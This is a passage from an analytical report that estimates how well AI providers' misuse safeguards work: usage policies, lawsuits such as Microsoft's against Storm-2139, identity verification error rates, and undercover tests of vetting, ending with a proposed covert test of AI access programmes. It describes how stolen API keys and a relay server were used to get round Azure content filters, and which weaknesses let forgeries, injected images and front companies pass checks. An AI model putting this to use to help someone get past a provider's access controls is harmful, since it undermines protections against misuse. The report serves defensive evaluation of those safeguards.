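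This is the strongest evidence covered here that a warning can reduce attempts, but it comes from a comparison of only two countries, and the adverts were not assigned at random. A British teenager was sentenced over vDOS just before the campaign began, and Webstresser was closed midway through it, after which 250 British customers were due police visits or warnings. The adverts also seem to have stopped the number of attacks from growing without reducing it, perhaps because they put off new customers more than regular ones. Collier (2021), a follow-up study, calls such campaigns "influence policing" and reports that arresting and sentencing key figures had little lasting effect.

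The adverts differed from a usage policy in almost every way that matters in deterrence research. They reached people while they were looking for a booter, took seconds to read, and came from the police. The audience was also unusually easy to discourage. Booter attacks rise in the school holidays, and the victims are mostly home users and gaming sites. Collier and colleagues cite research showing that when vDOS customers could no longer pay by PayPal, only 11 per cent of them switched to Bitcoin. Most opportunists apparently gave up rather than use a less convenient payment method, which suggests that an extra sign-up step at an AI provider might deter more people than a warning in its terms.

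### Microsoft's lawsuit against Storm-2139

Providers can also sue people who misuse their services. In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unidentified people connected with a group it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of the group collected customers' login credentials that had been exposed online and used them to access AI accounts. They then sold access to others, with instructions for producing nonconsensual sexual images of celebrities.

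Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025) explains how the scheme worked. The group had stolen API keys from paying customers. A user typed a request into a program called de3u, which passed it to a relay server run by the group. The server forwarded it to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with a stolen key attached, so the request appeared to come from the customer who owned the key. The group also found ways around the content filters, and its users produced thousands of harmful images.

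The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, who appeared to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but withheld their names because of possible criminal investigations. Members of the group blamed each other in online chats and in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and some published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft presents this reaction as evidence of "a powerful deterrent impact".

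The reaction shows that the group noticed the lawsuit and that some members were frightened or angry, but not how many stopped. According to Microsoft, the misuse would have continued beyond September 2024 if the company had not cancelled and replaced the stolen keys, three months before it went to court. Microsoft also says in its complaint that the defendants would probably start again if they obtained new keys. Replacing the keys therefore did more to stop that round of misuse than the lawsuit did, although seizing the website may have made the next round harder to organise.

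For an ordinary user of such a service, the chance of being sued was small. One email to Microsoft's lawyers mentioned a relay with more than 3,500 users. The complaint lists seven users as defendants, none under a real name. If the email's figure is right and all seven used that relay, about one user in 500 became a defendant. The penalty Microsoft sought was severe, at up to $2,500 for each of at least 2,500 acts of circumvention, or $6.25 million. On Nagin's account of deterrence, the small chance of being sued matters more than the size of the penalty.

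Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the company's cases, records the seizure of Storm-2139's domains but no arrest or judgment. Its entries on two phishing services report arrests in Nigeria and prison sentences in Egypt, so these lawsuits can lead to punishment, sometimes more than a year later. Microsoft also says its action against Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts, reduced fraudulent sign-ups by about 60 per cent. That reduction came from removing a major supplier, and Microsoft gives no period for the figure.

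Others have continued to steal access to AI models. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign of about 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, which Pillar Security traced to a single pseudonymous person. The campaign shows that at least one seller still thought the trade worth the risk a year after the lawsuit. There is no comparable count from before the lawsuit, so Microsoft may still have deterred others.

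Microsoft's complaint quotes the company's usage rules at length, but none of its seven claims is for breach of contract. Microsoft sued under laws on computer intrusion, copyright, trademarks and racketeering, and added two claims under Virginia law, one of them alleging that the defendants interfered with its contracts with real customers. Three of the seven users had apparently produced nothing that broke Microsoft's content rules, but Microsoft sued them because they had entered its systems without permission.

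### Licences on downloadable models

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can at least cancel a user's key, but the developer of a downloadable model can't cut off someone who has already copied the weights. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence terms already prohibited military use, and the company called the work unauthorised. The evidence came from papers that the researchers had published themselves, and Meta might never have known about the work without them.

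Every condition for deterrence was missing. The chance of detection was low, Meta had no account to close, and a lawsuit in an American court would hardly worry a Chinese military institute. The licence could still deter a company with lawyers and assets in a country where Meta might sue, but it appears to have had no effect on these users.

The terms have since changed. Within days of the Reuters report, Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including military use. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence. An analyst assessing misuse of an open model therefore needs to check whether its licence forbids that misuse. Even if Llama's terms had deterred someone, that person could have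 made the same attempt with another model, leaving the total number of attempts unchanged.

### What factor an analyst could use

The default multiplier for a written policy should be 1, meaning no change in the frequency of attempts, for every attacker class. Based on the reading studies, the possible benefit ranges from a fraction of one per cent to 2 per cent, which is negligible in an estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten. A frequency taken from the provider's own records already includes any effect the policy has.

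A slightly lower factor could be justified for opportunists if the provider shows them clear warnings at the right moment and visibly enforces its rules. A factor of 0.8 would be generous, because it roughly equals the combined effect of the five events in the booter study. In the earlier example of 100 attempts a year, it would reduce the opportunists' attempts from 80 to 64 and the expected number of people getting through by 8 per cent, from 20.7 to 19.1. These studies don't support a factor below 1 for organised criminals or state-linked groups.

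A provider could replace such guesses with an experiment, showing a warning to a random half of the accounts whose requests its filters had flagged and comparing how many in each half tried again. If 20 per cent normally try again, about 1,450 accounts in each half would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop to 16 per cent. First attempts are much harder to study because they are rare. If one new account in 10,000 attempts serious misuse, detecting a reduction of a fifth would take about 3.5 million new accounts in each half. A fall in flagged requests could also mean that people had learned from the warning to disguise their requests, so the provider would need testers to read a sample of the unflagged ones.

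The policy still has legal and practical uses. It gives a provider contractual grounds to close a paying customer's account, and Newman and Sawicki note that AI companies' terms can shift legal risks and remove some of a customer's grounds for suing. It also defines what monitoring should look for. Microsoft's abuse monitoring, for example, searches for behaviour that may break the company's code of conduct. That code also requires businesses that build products on Microsoft's models to detect fraudulent sign-ups and limit what users can enter. If those businesses comply, the policy may lead to working safeguards even if no misuser reads it, and an analyst can test and credit those safeguards separately.

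## Laboratory tests of identity verification

An identity check is easier to test than a usage policy. A laboratory can submit a forged driving licence or a stranger's passport and record whether the software accepts it. The US government has done this with dozens of commercial systems. Performance varied widely between products, and most were weakest at spotting forged documents.

### Four steps and their errors

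A remote check takes a few minutes with a phone. The software first reads the document by finding the card or page in the picture, extracting the name and other details, and cutting out the portrait. It then judges whether the document is genuine, for instance by comparing the printed details with those in the barcode. Next, it compares the portrait with a selfie. Finally, it tests whether the selfie shows a live person in front of the camera rather than a printed photo or a mask. Engineers call this last step liveness detection or presentation attack detection.

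Each step can wrongly refuse an honest applicant, and the last three can also wrongly accept an impostor. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025), the US federal standard, sets limits for most of these errors.

| Step | Impostor accepted | Honest applicant refused | NIST's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the document | – | System error: the software cannot process the document | – |
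| Judging authenticity | Document false acceptance: a forgery passes | Document false rejection: a genuine document fails | 10% for each |
| Matching the face | False match: two different people pass as one | False non-match: the software does not recognise the document's owner | 0.01% and 1% |
| Testing for liveness | Attack error: an imitation passes as a live face | Bona fide error: a live face fails as an imitation | Under 7% for accepted impostor attacks |

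NIST allows a document checker to accept up to one forgery in ten, but allows a face matcher to wrongly match only one pair of strangers in 10,000. A document checker that only just meets its limit therefore has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1, barely low enough to count as a protection layer.

A face matcher gives two pictures a similarity score, and the supplier sets the threshold at which they count as the same person. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but usually refuses more honest applicants. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reports that in an earlier round of government tests, most suppliers had trouble setting the threshold to hit a target false match rate.

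### Where a photo ID and a selfie rank

NIST also defines three identity assurance levels (IALs), which describe how thoroughly an organisation has established who someone is. NIST's *Identity Assurance Level Requirements* sets out the evidence needed for each level.

| Level | Evidence | Setting | Attacks it is meant to limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAL1 | One document or account, which may be of only "fair" strength | Remote or in person | Automated mass sign-ups, invented identities |
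| IAL2 | Two items, at least one of them "strong", or one "superior" item | Remote or in person | Also targeted attacks, basic forgery and stolen documents |
| IAL3 | As IAL2, plus a stored biometric such as a face image | In person, or at a supervised kiosk | Also advanced forgery |

A passport with a chip can count as superior evidence only if the software verifies the chip's digital signature. Otherwise it counts as strong at most, and a single strong document is not enough for IAL2.

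The photo ID that Anthropic requires satisfies the evidence rule for IAL1. To reach IAL2, Persona, which runs the check, would also have to read a passport's chip or collect a second piece of evidence, and Anthropic's help article mentions neither. IAL1 also requires the organisation to compare the applicant's details with a reliable source, such as the records of the agency that issued the document, and to confirm that the document belongs to the applicant. Anthropic may also request a selfie, which is one way to confirm that the document is the applicant's.

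OpenAI's check is just as hard to assign to a NIST level. OpenAI lists a mismatch between the ID portrait and the selfie among its reasons for refusal, so it compares faces. The KYC check it also requires may include a search of outside records. Neither company claims a NIST level or has to, since NIST wrote the standard for federal agencies and their suppliers. No check that applicants complete on their own phones can meet IAL3.

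### The Homeland Security tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested the steps of identity verification separately in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally, at a laboratory in Maryland. For each kind of error, it set both a threshold that an effective system should meet and a stricter goal.

| Step | Systems tested | Met DHS's threshold for wrongly accepting impostors | Lowest rate of wrong acceptance |
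|---|---|---|---|
| Document authenticity | 7 | 2 | 0.88% |
| Face match, against demographically similar impostors | 16 | 7 | Below 0.01% |
| Liveness, with the user asked to move or respond ("active") | 6 | 3 | 0% |
| Liveness, from the picture alone ("passive") | 12 | 1 | 1.7% |

The forged documents came from a DHS investigations laboratory. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of the seven document systems met the threshold on every measure. Microblink's *How Federal Benchmarking Exposed Real Separation in Identity Verification* claims that this system was the company's own product, which accepted 0.88 per cent of forgeries and refused 3.15 per cent of genuine documents. Another system refused only 0.6 per cent of genuine documents but accepted 13.8 per cent of forgeries.

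One system rejected more than 97 per cent of genuine documents and accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries. A forgery was thus at least three times as likely to pass as a genuine document, so the system performed worse than chance. Microblink's *Separating Signal from Noise* (2026) reports that nearly half of the systems did no better than chance. Microblink has an obvious interest in that comparison, but the published figures make it plausible.

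Face matching went much better. Ten of the 16 systems met every threshold in a test with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Three others, however, failed to recognise more than half of the honest volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that the median system made 11 times as many false matches when the impostor was demographically similar to the document's owner. A false match rate measured on random pairs of people therefore understates the risk from an impostor who can choose whose document to use.

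Liveness detection fell between the two. Only four of the 18 systems met the threshold for stopping imitations. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, the active system that stopped every imitation refused about 6 per cent of honest users, narrowly missing the threshold for accepting them. The best passive system, from the company Paravision, let through 1.7 per cent of imitations and refused fewer than 0.5 per cent of honest users.

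These rates are difficult to apply to an AI provider. DHS gave the systems code names, and the public mostly learns who made one when the vendor chooses to announce it, so the system a provider uses could be any of the anonymous ones or none of them. The documents were also American. Microblink describes more than 2,000 from 24 states, whereas Biometric Update mentions only Maryland and California. Anthropic accepts identity documents from most countries, and a system that can check the security features of a Maryland licence may be much worse at checking a licence from elsewhere.

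There is little evidence of a trend. DHS did not release detailed results for the twelve document systems that took part in the previous round. In face matching, many systems in that round had trouble extracting a usable face from the document, but by 2025 most rarely had this problem.

### How often honest people fail

An honest applicant has to pass every step, so the refusals add up. Suppose that a check refuses 10 per cent of genuine documents and 1 per cent of genuine face matches, as NIST permits, and that its liveness test refuses 3 per cent of live faces. If the errors are independent, the share of honest applicants it refuses is

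1 − 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 0.136

or about one in seven. A test of complete products found similar rates. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, had 3,991 people photograph their own documents and faces with their own phones for five products. Four of the products wrongly refused between 10.5 and 15.8 per cent of attempts, and the fifth refused 53.1 per cent. One product refused Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often than its average. The participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they could not correct a bad photo as a real applicant might.

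Lighting explains some of the refusals. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine commercial passive liveness systems on 634 volunteers, none of whom tried to deceive the systems. In office light, with a member of staff guiding the volunteer, seven systems refused fewer than 3 per cent of volunteers on every phone. Only four stayed below 3 per cent when volunteers took the selfie alone through an app, and only one did in near darkness. One system refused nobody in office light but 66 per cent of iPhone users in the dark. Howard and colleagues estimate that a typical system's error rate would rise from 1.4 per cent in office light to 2.8 per cent with the app and 5.4 per cent in the dark.

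Refusing honest applicants affects security because it pushes providers to allow more attempts. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 100 of them impostors, and the check refuses 13.6 per cent of the honest applicants and 90 per cent of the impostors. It turns away about 1,350 honest people and 90 impostors. A provider that barred everyone after one failure would lose about 15 honest customers for each impostor it stopped, which may explain why Anthropic allows several tries.

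### AI-generated documents and faces

Generative AI can now produce convincing images and video of documents and faces. NIST warns that attackers increasingly combine these with injection, which means inserting a false image into the data after the point of camera capture. It considers every kind of remote check vulnerable to some form of this attack, including a live video interview with trained staff. Requiring live capture and testing for liveness makes the attack harder, but NIST does not consider these measures sufficient.

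The DHS liveness results do not show how well systems detect injected images, because they cover presentation attacks, in which a person holds up or wears something in front of the camera. An injected image bypasses the camera, so a system that stops 98 per cent of masks and printed photos may do much better or much worse against injected video. The DHS document results do not include a separate rate for AI-generated forgeries. Biometric Update mentions a 2025 academic competition that found that detecting fake ID cards remains a challenge.

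NIST requires suppliers to test their image-analysis software against available forgeries and record the share it misses. NIST sets no maximum for that share, and suppliers have to disclose it only to clients who ask. An AI provider whose supplier follows these requirements could therefore ask for the figure and publish it.

Until somebody does, an analyst should treat the rate as unknown, because it could change the result greatly. If one forgery in ten were AI-generated and the best document system in the DHS tests missed half of those, its overall rate of accepting forgeries would rise from 0.9 to 5.8 per cent. If attackers learned of the weakness and all switched to AI-generated forgeries, the overall rate would be 50 per cent.

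### From step errors to one PFD

The chance that an impostor passes an identity check must be calculated separately for each kind of impostor, because no impostor has to beat all three steps. Someone with a forged document that carries their own photograph matches the photograph and is alive, so only the authenticity step can stop them. Multiplying the error rates of the three steps therefore makes the check look far more reliable than it is. At NIST's limits, the product is 0.1 × 0.0001 × 0.07, or seven in ten million.

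| What the impostor presents | Step that has to work | PFD at NIST's limits | PFD at the best DHS rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forged document and their own face | Authenticity | 0.1 | 0.009 |
| Someone else's genuine document and their own face | Face match | 0.0001 | Below 0.0001 |
| Someone else's genuine document and an imitation of that person's face | Liveness | 0.07 | 0.017 |

The last column uses Paravision's 1.7 per cent for liveness. One active system let nothing through, but that result does not prove its failure rate is zero. The column also combines results for products from different companies, so a provider would need more than one supplier to get these rates. If the provider does not ask for a selfie, the second and third rows no longer apply, and almost anyone holding someone else's genuine document gets through.

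Some impostors do have to beat two steps, for example because both the document and the face are fake. If the steps were independent, the PFD at NIST's limits would be 0.1 × 0.07 = 0.007. But both steps receive their pictures from the same phone, and often the same company judges them. Mobile ID World's *Anthropic Adds Mobile ID Verification for Claude via Persona* reports that Persona carries out both the document and the liveness checks for Anthropic. Suppose that in 2 per cent of these attempts a single weakness, such as a failure to notice injected images, defeats both steps. The PFD is then

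0.02 + 0.98 × 0.007 = 0.027

which is nearly four times the figure for independent steps. Without any evidence about the dependence, an analyst should use the better step's rate, 0.07.

If impostors choose the easiest route, the whole check has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1 at NIST's limits and about 0.017 at the best rates. A PFD of 0.1 is just low enough for a tenfold risk-reduction credit, while 0.017 would justify a credit of nearly sixtyfold. Five of the seven systems in the DHS document test accepted more than 10 per cent of forgeries, which suggests that most products on the market would qualify for no credit.

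Repeated attempts raise the chance that a forgery gets through. With three independent tries, a 10 per cent chance per try becomes 27 per cent. Tries with the same forgery are probably not fully independent, but the results for honest users show that a verdict can change with the light or the phone. To keep the chance below 10 per cent over three independent tries, a document system must accept no more than about 3.5 per cent of forgeries per try, and only one of the seven did.

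### Misusers with genuine documents

These tests measure whether a document is genuine and whether it belongs to the person holding the phone. A customer who applies under their own name and intends to misuse the model would pass even a perfect check, as would someone who verifies an account and then rents it to another person. An attacker with a stolen login may never face the check. A government can also issue a genuine passport in a false name, and the issuing agency's records would confirm it. NIST's standard does not cover whether a person is suitable for a service.

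The tests also do not cover faults in the provider's own systems, which can record the wrong result even when the liveness test is excellent. For example, some Daybreak Blue members lost access because of a verification fault. Posts in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, suggest this happened around 19 August 2026.

For misusers who use genuine documents, rented accounts or stolen logins, the identity check has a PFD of 1. If they make up half of all misusers and the PFD for the rest is 0.1, the combined PFD is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Even at the best DHS rates, the check as a whole qualifies for a tenfold credit only if these misusers make up no more than about 8 per cent of the total.

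## Undercover applications: testing who gets approved

A laboratory can test whether software detects a forged passport, but an access programme also depends on staff who read applications and decide whether to believe them. To test the whole process, someone has to apply with a false story and see whether the provider approves them. This resembles a proof test in process engineering, in which engineers stage the event that a protection layer is meant to stop.

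Researchers and government investigators have made undercover applications to sellers of shell companies, authorities that license radioactive materials, and makers of synthetic DNA. All three groups approved some of the applications. Only the shell-company test shows how much the response depended on who applied.

### Asking for an anonymous company

A shell company has no real business, but it can hold a bank account or own a house. If nobody has recorded who controls it, police who trace stolen money to the company cannot trace it any further. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering, therefore wants the authorities to be able to find out who owns any company. In practice, firms that sell companies must identify their customers.

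Findley, Nielson and Sharman, in *Global Shell Games*, tested whether firms that set up companies check their customers' identity. Posing as 21 invented consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what a company would cost and which identity documents the firm needed. They counted a reply as compliant if the firm asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID, and as non-compliant if it offered to set up a company without any identification. Of the firms that replied, 48 per cent did not ask for proper identification and 22 per cent asked for none.

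The researchers also varied the customer at random. In the control emails, the customer was a consultant from a rich country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. The corruption-risk customer came from a country such as Uzbekistan or Equatorial Guinea and advised on government procurement. The terrorism-risk customer was a citizen of Lebanon, Pakistan, Palestine or Yemen who worked in Saudi Arabia for Muslim charities. In another version, the customer offered to pay extra for confidentiality. The results in the table exclude the main US sample, which the researchers analysed separately.

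| Customer | Emails | No ID required | Some ID, not certified | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 1,118 | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% | 11.1% | 44.9% |
| Corruption risk | 429 | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% | 8.4% | 53.6% |
| Terrorism risk | 425 | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% | 10.1% | 58.1% |
| Offers extra payment | 381 | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% | 12.3% | 49.9% |

The corruption-risk customer was as likely as the control to be offered an anonymous company, so vetting gave no protection against that risk. The terrorism-risk customer was offered one about 40 per cent less often. In the US sample, the rate fell from 11.1 to 5.7 per cent. Both reductions are statistically significant, but far smaller than the tenfold reduction required of a protection layer.

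Most of the missing replies had nothing to do with risk. The researchers sent every silent firm a harmless email asking whether it was still in business, and 91 per cent of those outside the US sample ignored that too. But firms ignored the terrorism-risk customer 13 percentage points more often than the control, and since the emails were randomly assigned, the customer's profile is the likely reason. Some firms evidently dropped the suspicious customer without saying so. The profile did not prompt closer checks, as the share of firms asking for any identification fell from 35 to 26 per cent.

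Whether this vetting would earn credit as a protection layer also depends on how missing replies are counted. If every missing reply counts as a successful stop, the control customer's 8.7 per cent gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.087, which is just low enough. If only firms that replied are counted, the PFD is 97 out of 616, or 0.157, which is too high.

A customer can write to more than one firm. Findley and colleagues calculate a "Dodgy Shopping Count", the average number of firms a customer must approach to get an anonymous offer. It was 11.5 for the control, 11.3 for the corruption risk and 18.5 for the terrorism risk. A customer could send 18 emails in an afternoon. Someone who wants a frontier AI model has far fewer providers to try, so the failure rate at each one matters more.

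Reminding firms of the FATF rule made no significant difference, but in the US sample, mentioning that the tax authority enforced disclosure cut anonymous offers from 11.1 to 7.6 per cent. Offering to pay extra lowered the share of firms asking for certified ID from 18.9 to 14.2 per cent. AI providers also earn money from the customers they vet, so a test of their checks could include an applicant who promises to spend a lot.

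Location mattered more than most of the risk signals. The shopping count was 25.2 in tax havens, 12 in other developing countries and 7.8 in the rich countries of the OECD. *Anonymous shell companies*, by Allred, Findley and colleagues, also reports significantly lower compliance in OECD countries. Several countries that regulate these firms had near-perfect records, which suggests that vetting can work when someone outside the firm inspects it.

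The experiment probably understates how often a determined criminal would succeed. The researchers never submitted a document, so a firm that asked for a certified passport copy counted as compliant even if it would have accepted a forgery.

### A decade of new rules

*Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports a second round of about 5,400 emails from 2020 and 2021. Across all customers, anonymous offers rose from 8.7 to 10 per cent of approaches, and requests for certified ID fell from 9.7 to 5.6 per cent. Refusals rose from 10.5 to 14.5 per cent. The researchers warn that the two pools of firms differed and that the changes may be too slight to mean much. Still, there was no sign of improvement after governments had spent ten years tightening the rules.

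They also compared the first-round results with a database of financial regulation in 61 jurisdictions. Places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant firms, but the laws accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in compliance. An AI provider's published admission terms may be a similarly poor guide to whom it admits.

The same team then set up 12 real shell companies in places with different risks and asked 5,000 banks and 7,000 intermediaries for accounts, according to ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021). Requests that carried a terrorism risk were ignored or refused more often, but overall the risk profile made "almost no difference" to whether banks were willing to open an account. About a third of the replies that asked for documents did not specify that these had to identify the company's real owner,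 so a representative's passport would have been enough. The business routes into AI access programmes have a related gap, because the customer's administrator chooses the users.

Banks were also insensitive to how much money the company would bring in. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024), in *Banking bad?*, suggest that bank staff may have been following routines rather than weighing risk against reward. A reviewer who follows a fixed checklist will treat applicants consistently but will also pass anyone who has learned what is on it.

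### Buying radioactive material

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress, has tested the licensing of radioactive materials three times. The concern is a "dirty bomb", which uses ordinary explosives to scatter such material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issues some licences itself and leaves the rest to state governments.

| Test | What the investigators presented | Result |
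|---|---|---|
| 2007, licence | Postal applications from two companies that existed only on paper | One licence; the investigators withdrew the other application |
| 2007, purchase | The genuine licence, altered to remove its quantity limit | Both suppliers agreed to ship |
| 2016, licence | Applications from three companies with empty rented premises | One licence, two failures |
| 2022, purchase | Counterfeit licences from five shell companies with websites | Two orders succeeded; a third failed |

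*Nuclear Security* (Kutz, Aloise and Cooney, 2007) describes how easily the investigators got the first licence. An NRC examiner phoned after nine days to ask for corrections, including a written assurance that the machines would return to the company's office between construction sites. The company had no office or construction sites, but the investigators faxed the assurance, and the licence arrived four weeks after they applied. The NRC had given its examiners 12 screening criteria, such as searching for the company online, but an examiner who saw nothing suspicious could skip them all.

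The state examiner who handled the other application said she would visit the premises before granting a licence. There were no premises, so the investigators withdrew the application. The NRC suspended its licensing programme when it learned of the results, and later made visits to unknown applicants part of the process.

By the next test, investigators had to rent premises, though they did not make them look like a working business. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that officials' questions during the visits stopped two of the three applications. The third official accepted the investigators' assurances without examining key parts of the business. The investigators then got sellers to commit to supplying several batches that together reached the next danger category. The national tracking system did not cover the smaller quantities. A limit on each AI account would have the same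 weakness if one person could hold several accounts and nobody added up their use.

In the most recent test, the investigators bypassed the licensing authorities. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*, they sent sellers counterfeit licences made from images found on the internet. GAO had recommended in 2016 that sellers confirm such licences with the regulator, and still lists that recommendation as open. Restricted AI tiers are less exposed to forgery because the provider both grants permission and runs the software that checks it, so an outsider would need to take over an approved account instead of forging a licence.

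These tests are good at finding weaknesses but too small to yield a failure rate. One licence from three applications gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1 to 91 per cent for the true rate. The investigators also changed their method each time, so the results cannot be pooled. An analyst can use them to refuse credit to a check, such as one that relies on a document nobody verifies, but not to assign a PFD of 0.1.

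### Ordering disguised DNA

Esvelt (2024), in *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*, told the US Senate that a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had tested 38 firms that make custom DNA in October 2023 by ordering fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, with the FBI's approval. The customer used a pseudonym, had no connection with influenza research, and claimed to work for an organisation that does no laboratory experiments. Thirty-six of the 38 firms shipped the fragments.

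UNMC, a medical centre in Nebraska, quotes the team as calling the orders "lightly disguised". Quillette (2026) reports that only one firm detected a possible hazard and asked for proof of biosafety approval. Twelve of the 13 firms in the industry's biosecurity consortium shipped the order.

This test covered 38 providers, so its result is much firmer than GAO's. If these firms were typical, the true failure rate for such an order was between about 82 and 99 per cent, and the screening deserved no credit. But they may not have been typical. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites data on more than 700 known providers, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. Firms with no screening at all would presumably do no better than those tested.

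The providers broke no law. Esvelt points out that nobody tells them which researchers and projects are legitimate. AI providers have the same problem when a biologist asks for fewer restrictions.

The test also does not show which safeguard failed. Providers can screen the sequence, the customer or both, and here both should have raised questions. Because every provider received the same kind of order from the same kind of customer, the result does not show whether they would have treated a well-known virologist differently, or whether an undisguised sequence would have prompted them to look into the customer. Answering these questions would require randomly assigning each provider one of four versions of the order, pairing a plausible or implausible customer with a plain or disguised sequence.

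A later project comes closer to this design. *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, from the engineering biology research consortium EBRC, describes tests planned for 2024 and 2025 in which customers with different attributes would order sequences of varying risk. EBRC planned to consult providers and law enforcement on what to test. EBRC (2025) advises the US government to support such tests by trusted third parties. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that letting providers vouch for their own compliance had left dangerous gaps, and it wants outsiders to test the screening of customers as well as of sequences.

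### Testing how fast a banned user returns

AI providers could measure their own vetting in a similar way. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the source of the time-based uplift model described earlier, includes a "ban evaluation" that tests how well an identity check keeps banned users out.

In the main evaluation, testers receive a time penalty instead of a real ban, which makes the results less variable. The developer tells them each time they would have been banned. They still have a reason to avoid detection because each penalty worsens their result.

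The developer sets the size of that penalty with a ban evaluation, in which separate testers only look for ways past the identity check. Suppose these testers take five days on average to regain access after a ban, and a tester in the main evaluation would have been banned four times. The developer then adds 4 × 5 = 20 days to the time that tester spent evading the safeguards.

The result is only useful if the testers try hard. Clymer and colleagues recommend hiring people with proven skill at evading safeguards, paying them a bonus for success, and dropping those who do much worse than the others. Testers should hold no shares in the company, since doing poorly on the test would help the company release its product. They should also know as much about the safeguards as a real misuser could find out.

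The experts' adjustment for illegal methods, such as buying a stolen identity, could outweigh the measurement. If the experts believe a criminal can buy a verified account within a day, the 20 days in the example become 4. Illegal routes may well be the quickest, so the time law-abiding testers need is better treated as an upper limit on the delay than as an estimate of it.

Assuming a fixed delay per ban may also overstate the safeguard's effect, because the same way past the check may work again. If the first return takes five days and each later one takes one day, four bans cause a total delay of 8 days rather than 20. The testers should therefore go through several bans in a row, and the developer should time each return separately.

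Clymer and colleagues say that a developer needs to run the ban evaluation only once for a given set of identity checks, and that existing studies might already contain the answer. This seems optimistic, because forgeries may improve or stolen accounts may get cheaper while the checks stay the same, and the old figure would then overstate the delay.

The ban evaluation measures time, whereas LOPA needs a failure rate. The same testers could provide both if the developer also recorded how many of them failed to get back in before a deadline. But they only try to get an account, as a novice would, so the evaluation does not test whether a reviewer would approve a front company for a restricted tier.

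### A protocol for AI access programmes

A covert test could measure the share of false applicants who are approved, which OpenAI's and Anthropic's programme terms do not state. The design below combines random assignment from the shell-company study, realistic cover stories from the GAO tests, and motivated testers from the ban evaluation.

The test needs several kinds of false applicant, because each has to get past a different part of the process. It also needs honest applicants for comparison.

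| Applicant | What the tester presents | What the result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Honest control | Genuine identity and real work | How many good applicants the programme refuses |
| False purpose | Genuine identity, invented reason for access | Whether anyone checks the reason |
| Borrowed identity | A volunteer's document, another person's face | Whether the face check works in practice |
| Forged identity | A forged document and the tester's own face | Whether the forgery gets past both software and staff |
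| Front company | A registered business with a website and invented clients | Whether reviewers look behind the paperwork |

State-linked groups are missing from the table because a test could hardly imitate their resources. An analyst should assume that they get through.

The check has failed if a false applicant's account receives the restricted permission and the model then answers a harmless test request that it would refuse from an ordinary account. The tester should stop there. One trial should cover everything the rules allow a single applicant to do, including retaking a photograph and reapplying after a rejection. Otherwise the test measures the failure rate per submission, which is lower than the rate per person.

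The shell-company study shows why testers also need to set a deadline in advance and decide how to treat applications that get no answer. If honest applicants wait just as long, the delay is a backlog and should not count as protection.

**Number of trials.** As with alarm drills, 29 trials without a failure would support a PFD of 0.1 for one kind of applicant. But a good programme that wrongly approves only 2 per cent of such applicants would fail this test 44 per cent of the time. A test of 61 trials that allows up to two wrongful approvals gives equally strong evidence, and the same programme would pass it 88 per cent of the time.

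About 60 trials per group are also enough to compare false applicants with the honest controls. If the programme approves 90 per cent of honest applicants and 70 per cent of those with a false purpose, a test of that size has roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If the programme approved both groups equally often, its paperwork checks would not be reducing the risk.

Setting up sixty front companies would be too expensive, especially for a tier with entry conditions like those of Anthropic's Red Team Access. Recruiting real security firms to apply with one false element, such as an invented client, would be cheaper. If this still yields only a handful of trials, they can reveal weaknesses, as GAO's did, but should not be used to assign the tier a probability of failure on demand (PFD).

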